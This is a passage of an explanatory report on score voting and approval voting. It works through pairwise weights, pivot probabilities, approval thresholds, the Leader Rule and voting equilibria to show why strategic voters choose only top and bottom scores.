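# Strategic Exaggeration in Score Voting: Why Optimal Ballots Turn It into Approval Voting, and What That Means for Equal Influence

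## How score and approval ballots work

Score voting, also called range voting or evaluative voting, is a method for choosing one winner from several candidates. Each voter rates every candidate on a fixed numerical scale, such as 0 to 10, and the candidate with the highest total wins. The ratings are independent of each other, so a voter may give two candidates the same score, or give everyone a 10. Score voting is a cardinal method, meaning that voters rate candidates instead of ranking them.

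Approval Voting is Score Voting with only two scores, 0 and 1. Each voter marks ("approves") as many candidates as she wishes, and the candidate with the most marks wins.

Committees often use score ballots to evaluate grant applications, according to *The vote Package* (2021), a paper on vote-counting software. Approval voting got its name from Robert Weber, who proposed it as a graduate student at Cornell after his preferred candidates had lost two elections. Weber's *Approval Voting* (1995) describes one of them, the 1970 race for a US Senate seat in New York. The Conservative, James Buckley, won with 39 percent while two more liberal candidates split the rest. Brams and Fishburn use the same race to explain the method in an earlier article, also called *Approval Voting* (1978). They argue that some of the 61 percent would have approved both liberals, and Buckley would probably have lost.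 By 1995, professional societies with more than 400,000 members combined were choosing their officers by approval ballot. Fargo, North Dakota, used the method for city elections from 2020 until the state banned it in 2025.

### A small tally

Suppose three voters, Ruth, Sam and Tom, score three candidates from 0 to 10.

| Voter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Sam | 0 | 7 | 10 |
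| Tom | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| **Total** | **19** | **21** | **12** |

B wins, although B is nobody's favourite. Suppose the same people use approval ballots instead. If each approves every candidate they scored 5 or more, B wins again, with three approvals to A's two and C's one. If each approves only their favourite, A wins with two approvals and B gets none. An approval voter has to draw a line somewhere between her favourite and her least liked candidate, and the result can depend on where she draws it.

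Score Voting differs from Approval Voting by allowing scores between the lowest and the highest, and the length of the scale matters less. *Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems* (Smith, 2005) uses scores from 0 to 1, including fractions, and gives (0, 1, 0.4, 1) as a sample ballot for four candidates. On a 0 to 10 scale, that ballot becomes (0, 10, 4, 10). Multiplying every voter's scores by the same positive number multiplies every candidate's total by that number, so the order of the candidates doesn't change.

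### Only differences between scores count

Tom gave 9, 8 and 2. If he had added a point to each score, for a ballot of 10, 9 and 3, the totals would have been 20, 22 and 13. If he had taken two points off each, they would have been 17, 19 and 10. In all three cases B beats A by 2 and C by 9. Adding or subtracting the same number from every score on a ballot changes every candidate's total equally, so the margins between them stay the same.

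It makes sense, then, to read a ballot as a set of differences. The pairwise weight of a ballot for two candidates is the difference between the scores it gives them, and this is the ballot's whole force in the contest between those two. The tally above looks like this in pairwise weights, with a minus sign where the ballot favours the second candidate of the pair:

| Voter | A against B | B against C | A against C |
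|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Sam | −7 | −3 | −10 |
| Tom | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| **Sum** | **−2** | **9** | **7** |

The sums equal the margins in the original count. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, but B still beats A because Sam's 7 points outweigh their 4 and 1.

A voter can't set these weights independently. Ruth's weight for A against C is always the sum of her weights for A against B and for B against C, here 4 plus 6. Since no two scores can differ by more than 10, B's score only determines how those 10 points are divided between the other two contests. Raising B's score gives Ruth more weight for B against C and less for A against B.

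By the same reasoning, some ballots have the same effect as others. Brams and Fishburn point out that approving everyone has the same effect as approving no one, so only 7 of the 8 possible approval ballots for three candidates differ in effect. On a 0 to 10 scale, there are 1,331 possible ballots for three candidates, but only the 331 with a lowest score of 0 differ in effect, because every other ballot can be shifted down to one of these without changing its effect.

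All of this comes from adding scores and does not hold for grading methods in general. *Voting with Evaluations* (Macé, 2015) shows the contrast with Majority Judgment, which compares candidates by their median grade. In its example, one voter grades two candidates Good and Very Good, a second grades them Poor and Very Poor, and a third gives both the same grade. If the third voter's grade is Excellent, the medians are Good and Very Good, and the second candidate wins. If it is To Reject, the lowest grade, the medians are Poor and Very Poor, and the first candidate wins. The third voter therefore decides the winner despite grading both candidates equally, whereas under Score Voting her pairwise weight would be 0 and she would have no effect on that contest.

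Macé also proves something close to the converse. Among rules that rank candidates by comparing the grades they received on a scale with finitely many grades, only Score Voting with equally spaced grades meets three conditions. The rule treats all voters alike. It ranks one candidate above another whenever no voter grades the first lower and at least one grades the first higher. Finally, its ranking of two candidates stays the same when a single voter raises the grades of both by one step.

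### Utility and the honest ballot

We need a measure of what a voter wants to define an honest ballot and, later, to find the best ballot for her. Her utility for a candidate is a number for how good she thinks it would be if that candidate won. Utilities give more information than a ranking. For example, suppose a voter's utilities for candidates A, B, C and D are 50, 41, 32 and 20. If she judges risky prospects by their average utility, as Weber assumes voters do, she is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 70 percent chance of A and a 30 percent chance of D, since 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 41.

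Her utilities don't fit on a 0 to 10 scale, so she has to convert them. An honest ballot, as the term is used from here on, has scores proportional to her utilities, stretched so that her favourite gets the top score and her least liked candidate the bottom one. The recipe is to subtract the lowest utility from each, divide by the gap between highest and lowest, and multiply by the top score. Subtracting 20 leaves 30, 21, 12 and 0. Dividing by 30 and multiplying by 10 gives her honest ballot:

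| Candidate | Utility | Honest score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 |
| B | 41 | 7 |
| C | 32 | 4 |
| D | 20 | 0 |

B's score of 7 comes from the 70 percent in the lottery, and C's score of 4 means she would trade C for a 40 percent chance of A and a 60 percent chance of D. The conversion fully preserves how she weighs these four candidates against each other.

Menton (2010), in *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control*, builds the same step into the count. His variant of Score Voting replaces each score *s* with *k*(*s* − *n*)/(*m* − *n*), where *k* is the top of the scale and *m* and *n* are the highest and lowest scores on that ballot. Tom's 9, 8 and 2 would become 10, about 8.6 and 0. The rule leaves out any ballot whose scores are all equal, since the formula would divide by zero. The step has no effect when the top score is 1, as *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control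 Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) repeats from Menton. An approval ballot that gives any two candidates different scores already uses both ends of the scale.

Whether Tom's original ballot was less honest than the stretched one depends partly on convention. He may have meant 9 as "very good" on a scale that everyone reads the same way. Macé notes in a footnote that rescaling utilities is legitimate when people have no common utility scale, but that rescaling grades is not obviously right when all voters share one scale of grades. The stretched ballot is still the natural starting point for questions about influence, because a voter who doesn't use both ends of the scale gives up influence that the rules allow her.

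Stretching makes a voter's scores depend on who is running. If D drops out, the voter's lowest utility is 32, and her honest scores for A, B and C become 10, 5 and 0 instead of 10, 7 and 4. Menton gives a 15-voter example on a scale of 0 to 2 in which this changes the winner. Seven voters give A 2 points and the others nothing, four give B 2 points and the others nothing, and four give C 2, B 1 and A 0. A wins with 14 points to B's 12 and C's 8. If C drops out and the voters rescale, the last group's 1 for B becomes a 2, and B beats A by 16 to 14. In plain Score Voting, removing a loser can't change the winner if voters keep their other scores the same, but voters who are honest in the sense just defined would rescale them.

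### What the rescaling throws away

Suppose another voter has utilities of 5, 4.1, 3.2 and 2 for the same four candidates, measured in the same units as the first voter's. She has a tenth as much at stake, but her honest ballot is also 10, 7, 4 and 0. Rescaling discards how strongly a voter cares about the election compared with other voters, so a nearly indifferent voter's ballot counts the same as a desperate voter's.

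This is clearest with two candidates, because every honest ballot from a voter with any preference is a 10 and a 0. Weber describes an election in which just over half the voters slightly prefer the first candidate and the rest strongly prefer the second. Suppose 51 voters would each gain 1 unit of utility if the first candidate won, and 49 would each gain 10 units if the second won. The first candidate wins by 510 points to 490, though electing the second would bring a total gain of 490 units against 51. Weber notes that a person who didn't yet know which group she would be in would want a method that elects the second candidate. He also argues that no method confined to a single election can do so when voters act in their own interest, since a voter with a slight preference has no reason to understate it.

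If voters could report their utilities unscaled, a single voter could dictate the result by giving her favourite an enormous score, such as a million. Macé observes that the fixed ends of the scale are there partly to prevent this.

### When a ballot matters

In the first tally, A had 19 points, B had 21 and C had 12. Now a fourth voter, Una, adds her ballot. If she scores A, B and C 10, 7 and 0, A wins by 29 to 28. If she scores them 10, 9 and 0, B wins by 30 to 29. B was 2 points ahead of A, so Una could elect A only by scoring A more than 2 points above B.

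With only three other voters, almost any ballot might change the result. Una could even have elected C by giving C a 10 and the others 0. In a city of 100,000 voters, the totals run to hundreds of thousands of points, and the winner usually leads by far more than 10. If B leads A by 4,000 points, B wins however Una scores them. Her ballot changes the winner only when the top two candidates are so close that the difference between her scores for them covers the gap.

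Such near-ties are rare in a large electorate. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) cites Anthony Downs's 1957 conclusion that the expected benefit of voting therefore rarely outweighs even a small burden of going to the polls, since a voter benefits only when she is pivotal, meaning that her ballot decides the result. Once she is in the booth, that burden is in the past, and the small chance of a near-tie shrinks the value of every ballot she might cast in the same proportion. Her choice among ballots then depends on which two candidates would be in front if the election were close.

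Weber builds his account of the voter's decision on this idea. For each pair of candidates, the voter estimates a "close-race" probability, which is the chance that a near-tie, if one occurs, will be between those two. In Myerson and Weber's *A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (1993), voters likewise act on both their opinions of the candidates and their beliefs about which pairs are in contention. Opinion polls are the obvious source of such beliefs.

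A voter's beliefs about which candidates might tie matter because her ballot has much more weight in some contests than in others. The voter who honestly scores A, B, C and D at 10, 7, 4 and 0 has a weight of 10 between A and D, 7 between B and D, and only 3 between A and B. If the polls put A and B well ahead of the rest, the only contest her ballot could plausibly decide is between those two, where she is using 3 of her 10 available points. She could use all 10 by lowering B to 0, but her ballot would then no longer help B against D in the less likely event that those two tie.

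Under standard assumptions about large elections, a voter does best, given her utilities and her beliefs about close races, by giving every candidate either the top or the bottom score, which is all that an approval ballot allows. Her choice can also affect other voters' influence. In the first tally, suppose Ruth lowers B's score from 6 to 0 while Sam and Tom keep their ballots. B falls to 15 points, and A, Ruth's favourite, wins with 19. If Sam, who put A last, responds by raising B's score to the maximum of 10, A still wins by 19 to 18.

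## Why the best ballot uses only the top and bottom scores

The voter whose utilities for A, B, C and D were 50, 41, 32 and 20 had an honest ballot of 10, 7, 4 and 0. From here on, those scores can also serve as her utilities, because the conversion divides every difference between two utilities by 3 and so can't change which ballot is best for her.

Her ballot helps her when it swings a near-tie from a candidate she likes less to one she likes more. If it elects A instead of C, she gains 6, the difference between her utilities for the two. Such a near-tie is unlikely, so her expected gain is 6 times a small probability.

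### The expected gain from a ballot

In Myerson and Weber's model, that probability is proportional to the pairwise weight: a ballot with a weight of 10 between two candidates is ten times as likely to swing a near-tie as a ballot with a weight of 1. The pivot probability *p*(*ij*) is the chance per point of weight that candidates *i* and *j* are so nearly tied for first place that the ballot decides between them. If *s* stands for the scores on the ballot and *u* for the voter's utilities, the expected gain from casting the ballot instead of abstaining is

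gain = sum over all pairs *ij* of (*s*(*i*) − *s*(*j*)) × *p*(*ij*) × (*u*(*i*) − *u*(*j*)).

A pair of candidates adds to the gain when the voter gives the higher score to the one she prefers. It subtracts from the gain when she gives the higher score to the other, because her ballot might then decide a near-tie in that candidate's favor.

The proportionality is plausible in a large electorate. If the polls leave the final margin between A and C uncertain by a thousand points or so, C is about as likely to lead by 2 points as by 8. A weight of 10 therefore overturns roughly ten times as many of these small leads as a weight of 1. With only a few voters, the assumption can fail, and a middle score can then be best.

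The formula also assumes, as Weber states in *Approval Voting*, that the voter cares only about who wins, not by how much. It ignores near-ties among three or more candidates as well. *Efficacy, power and equity under approval voting* (Fishburn and Brams, 1981) justifies this for a model in which the other voters pick their approval ballots at random. In that model, as the electorate grows, a near-tie among three candidates becomes vanishingly rare compared with one between two.

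The best ballot depends only on the ratios between pivot probabilities, so we can use Weber's close-race probabilities, which add up to 1, in their place. Suppose our voter estimates these at 0.2 for A and B, 0.2 for A and C, 0.5 for B and C, 0.1 for C and D, and 0 for the other two pairs. The table compares her honest ballot with the top-and-bottom ballot (10, 10, 0, 0).

| Contest | Pivot probability | Utility difference | Honest weight | Honest gain | Top-and-bottom weight | Top-and-bottom gain |
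|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.2 | 6 | 6 | 7.2 | 10 | 12 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 10 | 15 |
| C and D | 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **15.1** | | **27** |

By exaggerating, she gives up her influence between A and B and between C and D, which was worth 3.4 to her, but gains 15.3 in the other two contests. Near-ties are rarer in larger electorates, but this reduces the value of both ballots in the same proportion, so the honest ballot is worth 56 percent as much as the exaggerated one whatever the size of the electorate.

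### One number for each candidate

Checking every possible ballot this way would be tedious, but the sum can be regrouped by candidate. B's score appears in two of the terms above, the one for A and B and the one for B and C. Collecting everything that multiplies B's score gives 0.2 × (7 − 10) + 0.5 × (7 − 4) = 0.9. In general, let

*g*(*i*) = sum over all rivals *j* of *p*(*ij*) × (*u*(*i*) − *u*(*j*)).

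Then the expected gain from the ballot is the sum over candidates of *s*(*i*) × *g*(*i*). Each extra point for B raises our voter's expected gain by 0.9, because it subtracts 0.6 by weakening her support for A over B and adds 1.5 by strengthening her support for B over C. The values for A, C and D are 1.8, −2.3 and −0.4. Her honest ballot has an expected gain of 10 × 1.8 + 7 × 0.9 − 4 × 2.3 = 15.1, as before.

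Several authors use this quantity under different names. Weber calls it a candidate's prospective ranking. Lehtinen (2008), in *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting*, writes it out for three candidates, crediting Samuel Merrill and a 1990 work by Carter, and has voters approve a candidate when it is positive. Ossipoff, in *Approval Strategy*, an undated web article, calls it strategic value and explains why the regrouping works. If a voter hasn't approved *j*, approving *i* lets her swing a near-tie between them towards *i*, which is worth *p*(*ij*) × (*u*(*i*) − *u*(*j*)). If she has approved *j*, approving *i* cancels the advantage she was giving *j* over *i*, which is worth the same amount. So the value of a point for *i* doesn't depend on the rest of the ballot.

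Score Voting lets the voter choose each score separately, and her expected gain changes linearly with each one. If *g*(*i*) is positive, every extra point helps, so she should give *i* the top score, and if it is negative, every point hurts, so she should give *i* the bottom score. Our voter should therefore cast (10, 10, 0, 0), and no other ballot on a 0 to 10 scale reaches 27. The same argument holds for a finer scale, such as 0 to 100 or one that allows fractions.

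By the same numbers, giving B an honest 7 instead of a 10 loses her 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, and giving C an honest 4 instead of a 0 loses her 4 × 2.3 = 9.2. Most of the honest ballot's shortfall therefore comes from scoring C above 0, because C is the main rival of the two candidates she likes better.

When *g*(*i*) is exactly zero, all scores for *i* are equally good. If a voter has utilities 10, 5 and 0 for three candidates and thinks all three possible ties are equally likely, she can give her middle candidate 0, 5 or 10 and expect the same gain, so her honest ballot is as good as any. But if her utility for the middle candidate were 5.1, she should give the top score, and if it were 4.9, the bottom one.

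The best score for a candidate depends only on the sign of *g*. The size of *g* doesn't measure how much the voter likes the candidate. In the example, she prefers C to D, but *g* is lower for C because C is in more of the contests that matter and points for C do more harm.

The sign of *g* is never in doubt for a voter's favourite and least liked candidates. No rival has a higher utility than the favourite, so none of the terms in the favourite's *g* is negative, and by the same reasoning none of the least liked candidate's is positive. Smith (2005) proves without using probabilities that a voter never loses by giving her favourite the maximum score, because raising a candidate's score can only change the winner to that candidate. In a three-candidate race, she only has to decide how to score the middle candidate.

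Fishburn and Brams call voters dichotomous if they like all the acceptable candidates equally and dislike all the others equally. For these voters, every acceptable candidate's *g* is zero or positive and every unacceptable candidate's is zero or negative, whatever the polls show. Their honest ballots already use only the top and bottom scores.

### The approval threshold

The condition for a top score can also be written as a comparison of utilities. *g*(*i*) is positive when *u*(*i*) is greater than

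[sum over rivals *j* of *p*(*ij*) × *u*(*j*)] ÷ [sum over rivals *j* of *p*(*ij*)].

The approval threshold for *i* is the average utility of *i*'s rivals, with each rival weighted by how likely it is to be the one tied with *i*. The voter is asking whether *i* is better than its probable opponent in a tie.

| Candidate | Utility | Threshold | *g* | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 10 |
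| B | 7 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 6.9 | −2.3 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 4.0 | −0.4 | 0 |

C has the highest threshold because its likely opponents are B and A, whom the voter rates well. D's only likely opponent is C, so D's threshold is C's utility.

In principle, then, each candidate has a different threshold. The thresholds are all the same if the pivot probability of a pair is the product of two numbers, one for each candidate, as it would be if candidates came into contention independently. Smith (2009), in *Range voting optimal strategy theorem*, proves that the threshold is then the average utility of all the candidates, weighted by those numbers. He uses each candidate's chance of winning as that number. If our voter puts the chances of A, B, C and D at 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the threshold is 2 + 2.8 + 1.2 + 0 = 6, and she should give top scores to A and B. If she expects a better winner,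 the threshold is higher and she should support fewer candidates. With chances of 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, for example, it is 8.2, and she should give a top score to A alone.

Under the product form, the threshold is the utility the voter expects from the winner. Ossipoff restates this as a test in which the voter asks whether she would rather have a given candidate in office than hold the election. If so, she should approve that candidate. The test's accuracy depends on how well candidates' chances of winning approximate their chances of being in a tie.

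### When every tie is equally likely

A voter who knows nothing about how others will vote has no reason to think one tie more likely than another, so she treats all the pivot probabilities as equal. In that case, *g*(*i*) is proportional to the difference between *u*(*i*) and her average utility across all the candidates. She should give the top score to every candidate above that average and the bottom score to every candidate below it. Our voter's average is 5.25, so she would again support A and B.

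This is the mean-utility rule, which was found more than once around 1980. Fishburn and Brams derive it for a large electorate with ties broken at random. They assume that each of the other voters independently picks an approval ballot, and that all ballots are equally likely except those that approve everyone or no one, which are excluded. They report that Hoffman, Merrill and Weber had reached the same rule, Hoffman by a similar derivation and the other two by different ones. Smith's weighted threshold reduces to this rule when the chances are equal.

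The average must cover only candidates with a real chance of winning. Suppose two more candidates, E and F, enter the race, and neither could win. Their pivot probabilities are zero, so their arrival doesn't change *g* for the other four candidates, and our voter still shouldn't support C. But her utility for both E and F is 0, which brings her average over all six candidates to 3.5. Using that average would wrongly give C, at 4, a top score. Fishburn and Brams avoid this mistake by counting only serious contenders.

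Voting by the mean-utility rule is exaggeration in the sense of this report, because the voter moves B from 7 to 10 and C from 4 to 0 to maximise her influence. Some authors, including Weber and Lehtinen, call such voting "sincere" because it doesn't use polls.

### When one candidate clearly leads

Voters can usually learn something from polls about who is ahead. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, considers voters who know the expected order of finish, with no expected ties. The only uncertainty comes from the count, which misses each approval with a small fixed probability. He argues that some ties are then far more likely than others. For any candidate other than the leader, the most likely tie for first place is with the leader, and as the electorate grows, the probability of a tie with anyone else becomes negligible in comparison. For the leader, the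 most likely tie is with the runner-up.

One pivot probability is therefore much larger than the rest in each candidate's *g*, and the threshold becomes the utility of a single rival. The voter should approve only the candidates she prefers to the leader, plus the leader if she prefers the leader to the runner-up. Laslier named this the Leader Rule in a 2009 article of the same name. To apply it, she needs to know only her ranking of the candidates and who the leader and runner-up are, not her utilities.

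Our voter prefers A to B, B to C, and C to D. If the polls put A first and B second, she should support only A. If C leads and A is second, she should support A and B. If D leads, she should support A, B and C no matter who is second.

Laslier mentions the 2000 US presidential election, in which George W. Bush's certified margin over Al Gore in Florida was 537 votes. Many people said afterwards that the state's 97,421 Ralph Nader voters had acted irrationally by ignoring the possibility of a near-tie between Bush and Gore. Under Approval Voting, the Nader voters who preferred Gore to Bush would not have had to choose between Nader and Gore. Following the rule, they would have approved both, whether Bush or Gore was ahead.

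Ossipoff's simpler advice for races with two clear frontrunners is to approve the frontrunner you prefer and everyone you like better. It agrees with the Leader Rule whenever the voter prefers the leader to the runner-up, but can differ when she prefers the runner-up. If D leads and A is second, Ossipoff's advice has our voter approve only A. The Leader Rule has her approve B and C as well, because if either tied for first, it would most probably be with D, whom she likes least. The eigenletter, a newsletter, reports that Rob LeGrand found the Leader Rule independently in 2002.

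### Between ignorance and a settled order

Most voters have some idea of how the candidates will finish but don't know the exact order. One way to model this partial knowledge is a method by Lorrie Cranor, which Lehtinen uses in his simulations. It draws a bell curve around each candidate's predicted vote share, with a standard deviation σ that measures how unsure the voter is of the prediction. The relative pivot probability of a pair is the overlap between the predicted winner's curve and the curve of the weaker member of the pair. If *d* is the distance between these two candidates' predicted shares, the overlap is 2Φ(−*d*/2σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

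For example, suppose the polls give X 45 percent, Y 35 and Z 20. A voter has utilities of 10 for Z, 3 for X and 0 for Y, so her only decision is about X. If σ is 5 percentage points, the pivot probability is 0.317 for X and Y and 0.012 for X and Z. X's *g* is then 0.317 × 3 − 0.012 × 7, or about 0.87, so she should give X the top score, as the Leader Rule recommends. If σ is 20 points, the two probabilities are 0.80 and 0.53, X's *g* is about −1.3, and X should get the bottom score. The mean-utility rule also gives X the bottom score, because X's utility of 3 is below her average of 4.3. Her trust in the polls determines whether she should support X as a compromise or only her favourite, but in neither case should she use an intermediate score.

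### Smith's two theorems

Smith's 2005 paper reaches the same conclusion from two sets of assumptions. His Theorem 3, which is close to the argument above, assumes that a near-tie for first place that your ballot could change is very unlikely, that near-ties among three or more candidates are so much rarer that they can be ignored, and that your chance of breaking a tie between two candidates is proportional to the difference between your scores for them. Under these conditions, some top-and-bottom ballot is either the best possible or negligibly worse than the best.

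The theorem is correct, but Smith's proof has a gap. He starts with the most important possible tie, the one with the largest product of probability and utility difference, and gives one of its candidates the maximum score and the other the minimum. He argues that no change can improve on this because every other pair matters less, but one candidate's score affects several pairs at once.

Suppose a voter's utilities are 10 for K, 10 for L, 5 for M and 0 for N. The pivot probabilities are 0.3 for M and N, 0.25 each for K and M and for L and M, 0.1 each for K and N and for L and N, and 0 for K and L. A tie's importance is its pivot probability times the difference in utility between the two candidates. The most important tie is between M and N, at 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, followed by the ties of K and L with M, at 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 each. Raising M's score helps the voter in the first tie but hurts her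 in the other two, so M's *g* is 1.5 − 1.25 − 1.25 = −1. She should therefore give M the bottom score along with N, even though this gives up all her influence between them, because the ties of K and L with M together matter more.

Theorem 2 assumes that the candidates can be ranked by their chances of winning, with each one's chance hugely greater than the next one's. It doesn't need the chance of breaking a tie to be proportional to the score difference. Smith shows that the ranking assumption holds in a model where the electorate is very large and the other voters' totals follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on the polls. The voter can then score the candidates one at a time, from the most likely winner down, ignoring those still to come. Her score for candidate X can affect the result only by deciding whether X beats the candidates already scored, and more points can only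 help X. So she gives X the maximum if she prefers X to the winner she would otherwise expect, and the minimum if she prefers that winner.

This procedure sounds like the Leader Rule, but the two can disagree about candidates who are far behind. In one of Smith's examples, candidates A, B, C and D have poll totals in the proportions 100, 80, 70 and 10, and a voter's utilities are 0 for A, 20 for B, 25 for D and an enormous number for C. The Leader Rule would have her approve B, C and D, since she prefers all three to the leader, but Smith's procedure gives D the minimum score.

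The models differ over how D could get into a tie. In Laslier's model, a tie involving D would almost certainly be with A. In Smith's, the most likely way for D to tie is for all four candidates to finish near 65, the average of their totals, so D might be tied with C, whom the voter badly wants to win. Laslier warns that the bell curve is unreliable for comparing the probabilities of very rare events, so he used exact binomial probabilities. Smith had already considered this problem and argued that his method still works. The difference matters little in practice, because a candidate polling a tenth of the leader's total will almost never be in a tie.

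A voter who knows every other ballot does not need to consider probabilities. Under Smith's Theorem 4, she can give the maximum score to the best candidate she can elect and to everyone she likes better, and the minimum to the rest. This holds for any number of voters.

### When the best ballot skips a candidate

The argument shows that the best ballot uses only the top and bottom scores, but not that the top scores all go to the candidates the voter likes most. The reason is easiest to see in a version of the model that uses regret instead of utilities.

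Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and a voter ranks the candidates and assigns each pair a probability of finishing first and second. Once she knows the top two, she will wish she had given 1 to the one she prefers and 0 to the other. Her regret is the total distance between these ideal scores and the scores she gave them. If a candidate has probability *a* of being the one she prefers of the top two and probability *b* of being the other, a score of *s* adds *a*(1 − *s*) + *bs* to her expected regret. This is a straight line in *s*, so the best score is 1 if *a* is greater than *b* and 0 if *b* is greater than *a*.

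Now suppose she prefers *p* to *q* to *r* to *s*, and expects the top two to be either *p* and *q* or *r* and *s*. She prefers *p* in the first pair and *r* in the second, so she should approve only *p* and *r*, even though she likes *q* better than *r*.

This kind of regret ignores how much the voter cares about each contest, so it can lead to a different ballot. Suppose her utilities for candidates A, B and C are 10, 9 and 0. She thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the top two will be A and B, and a 40 percent chance that they will be B and C. The regret model gives B a 0 because the contest between A and B is more likely. Under the gain formula, B's *g* is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 9 = 3, so the best score for B is the maximum. This is because she has only 1 unit of utility at stake in the likelier contest and 9 in the other.

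The best ballot can skip a candidate even when the utilities are specified. Weber gives the same case for any four utilities in descending order, with half the close-race probability on the top pair and half on the bottom pair. With our first voter's utilities of 10, 7, 4 and 0, *g* is 1.5 for A, −1.5 for B, 2 for C and −2 for D. The ballot (10, 0, 10, 0) gains 35. The ballot (10, 10, 0, 0), which was best under her earlier beliefs, gains nothing because it doesn't separate the candidates in either possible tie.

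Smith gives an example of how such beliefs might arise, which he learned from LeGrand and traces to Steven Brams. Two liberals and two conservatives are running. The liberals are roughly tied with each other, as are the conservatives, but nobody knows which pair will be ahead. A voter who prefers both liberals to both conservatives should still give top scores to one liberal and one conservative.

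LeGrand (2008), in *Computational Aspects of Approval Voting and Declared-Strategy Voting*, uses Merrill's term "skipping" for ballots like this and points out that they are never the only best choice for a voter who knows how everyone else will vote. If C and D were certain to tie, she could approve B as well as A and C without hurting her result. If A and B were certain to tie, approving A alone would do as well as approving A and C. She skips B only because her one ballot has to cover both possible ties.

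Weber also gives a condition that rules out skipping. For any two candidates, their relative chances of being in a close race with a third must be the same whoever the third is. This is the product form again, which gives every candidate the same threshold. The condition fails in the example with the liberals and conservatives, where a liberal's most likely opponent is the other liberal. Smith's simulations with four and five candidates suggest that a voter loses little by assuming the condition anyway, because the best possible ballot typically improved on a simple threshold ballot by about one part in a thousand.

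## Why score and approval elections then have the same outcomes

A group can make decisions by rescaling each member's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adding them up. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, showed that this is the only method that meets weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's conditions for turning individual preferences into a collective one. The method is the same as Score Voting on a scale of 0 to 1 when voters honestly report their rescaled utilities. But Dhillon and Mertens also remarked that voters, unless there are very few of them, will see that they have the most effect by giving every option a 0 or a 1. They concluded that in use the method "seems to be 'approval voting'".

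The single-voter argument supports the remark, since the top and bottom scores serve a voter best whatever she believes about close races. A whole electorate is harder to analyse. Voters get their beliefs from polls, and the polls depend on how everyone else means to vote, so a new kind of ballot might change the polls, then the beliefs, and then the winner. Also, a strategic voter whose *g* for a candidate is exactly zero may still give that candidate a middle score, which an approval ballot doesn't offer. *Preference intensity representation* (Nuñez and Laslier, 2014) deals with both problems for large electorates.

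### Beliefs that the votes bear out

In Myerson and Weber's model, voters fall into a few types, each with its own utilities and its own share of the electorate. All voters hold the same pivot probabilities, as if they had all read the same polls, and each casts a ballot that maximizes their expected gain. These ballots determine each candidate's expected total.

The *ordering condition* links voters' beliefs about ties to the candidates' expected totals. If A's expected total is higher than C's, a tie between A and any third candidate must be much likelier than a tie between C and that same candidate. "Much likelier" means that the smaller probability is at most ε times the larger, where ε is a small positive number. A *voting equilibrium* is a pattern of ballots for which, however small ε is, some set of pivot probabilities satisfies the ordering condition, given the totals, and makes every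 ballot a best one for the voter casting it. Myerson and Weber proved that at least one equilibrium always exists.

Take an electorate of 70,000 in four groups, voting by approval. Everyone expects A to finish first, B second and C third.

| Order of preference | Voters | Utilities for A, B, C | Approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20,000 | 10, 9, 0 | A |
| B, A, C | 20,000 | 9, 10, 0 | B |
| C, A, B | 18,000 | 1, 0, 10 | C and A |
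| C, B, A | 12,000 | 0, 1, 10 | C and B |

A and B are by far the most likely to tie, so each voter approves exactly one of them. C's supporters also approve C. A gets 38,000 approvals, B 32,000 and C 30,000. This is the order everyone expected, so the outcome is an equilibrium.

The same electorate has another equilibrium. Suppose the polls show all three candidates level. The ordering condition then doesn't determine which tie is likelier, and voters might think a tie between A and B nine times as likely as either of the others. For a voter with utilities 10, 9 and 0, *g* for B is proportional to 9 × (9 − 10) + 1 × (9 − 0) = 0, so she doesn't mind whether she approves B. Every other voter is likewise indifferent about her middle candidate. If half of A's supporters also approve B, half of B's also approve A, and C's supporters approve only C, each candidate gets 30,000 approvals, as the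 polls predicted. C may then win, although 40,000 of the 70,000 voters like C least.

This equilibrium is fragile. If voters came to think a tie between A and C was slightly more likely than one between B and C, *g* for A would become positive for all of B's supporters, and A's total would jump to 40,000. But it meets the definition of an equilibrium, and it shows how strategic voters can end up using middle scores. On a 0 to 2 scale with the same beliefs, A's supporters could all cast (2, 1, 0), B's (1, 2, 0) and C's (0, 0, 2). Each candidate would get 60,000 points, and more than half of the voters would be using a middle score, even though all of them are strategic.

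### Three kinds of ballot

To handle such cases, Nuñez and Laslier sort the ballots that a voting rule allows into three types. An *abstention ballot* gives every candidate the same score. An *interior ballot* gives at least two different scores and is a weighted average of other allowed ballots. All other ballots are *extremal ballots*.

The ballot (2, 1, 0) is interior because it lies halfway between (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 0). The honest ballot (10, 7, 4, 0) is also interior. It is 30 percent (10, 0, 0, 0), 30 percent (10, 10, 0, 0) and 40 percent (10, 10, 10, 0). Under Score Voting the extremal ballots are exactly the top-and-bottom ballots that separate at least two candidates. With three candidates, lengthening the scale adds a great many ballots but no extremal ones:

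| Scale | Abstention | Interior | Extremal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 (approval) | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 0 to 2 | 3 | 18 | 6 |
| 0 to 10 | 11 | 1,314 | 6 |

### Replacing a middle score with a mixture

The gain formula is linear in the scores, so for the 20,000 supporters of A who cast (2, 1, 0), the gain from that ballot is the average of the gains from (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 0). In equilibrium (2, 1, 0) is a best ballot for them, so neither of the other two can be better. If the gains from those two differed, the higher one would exceed the average, so all three ballots are equally good.

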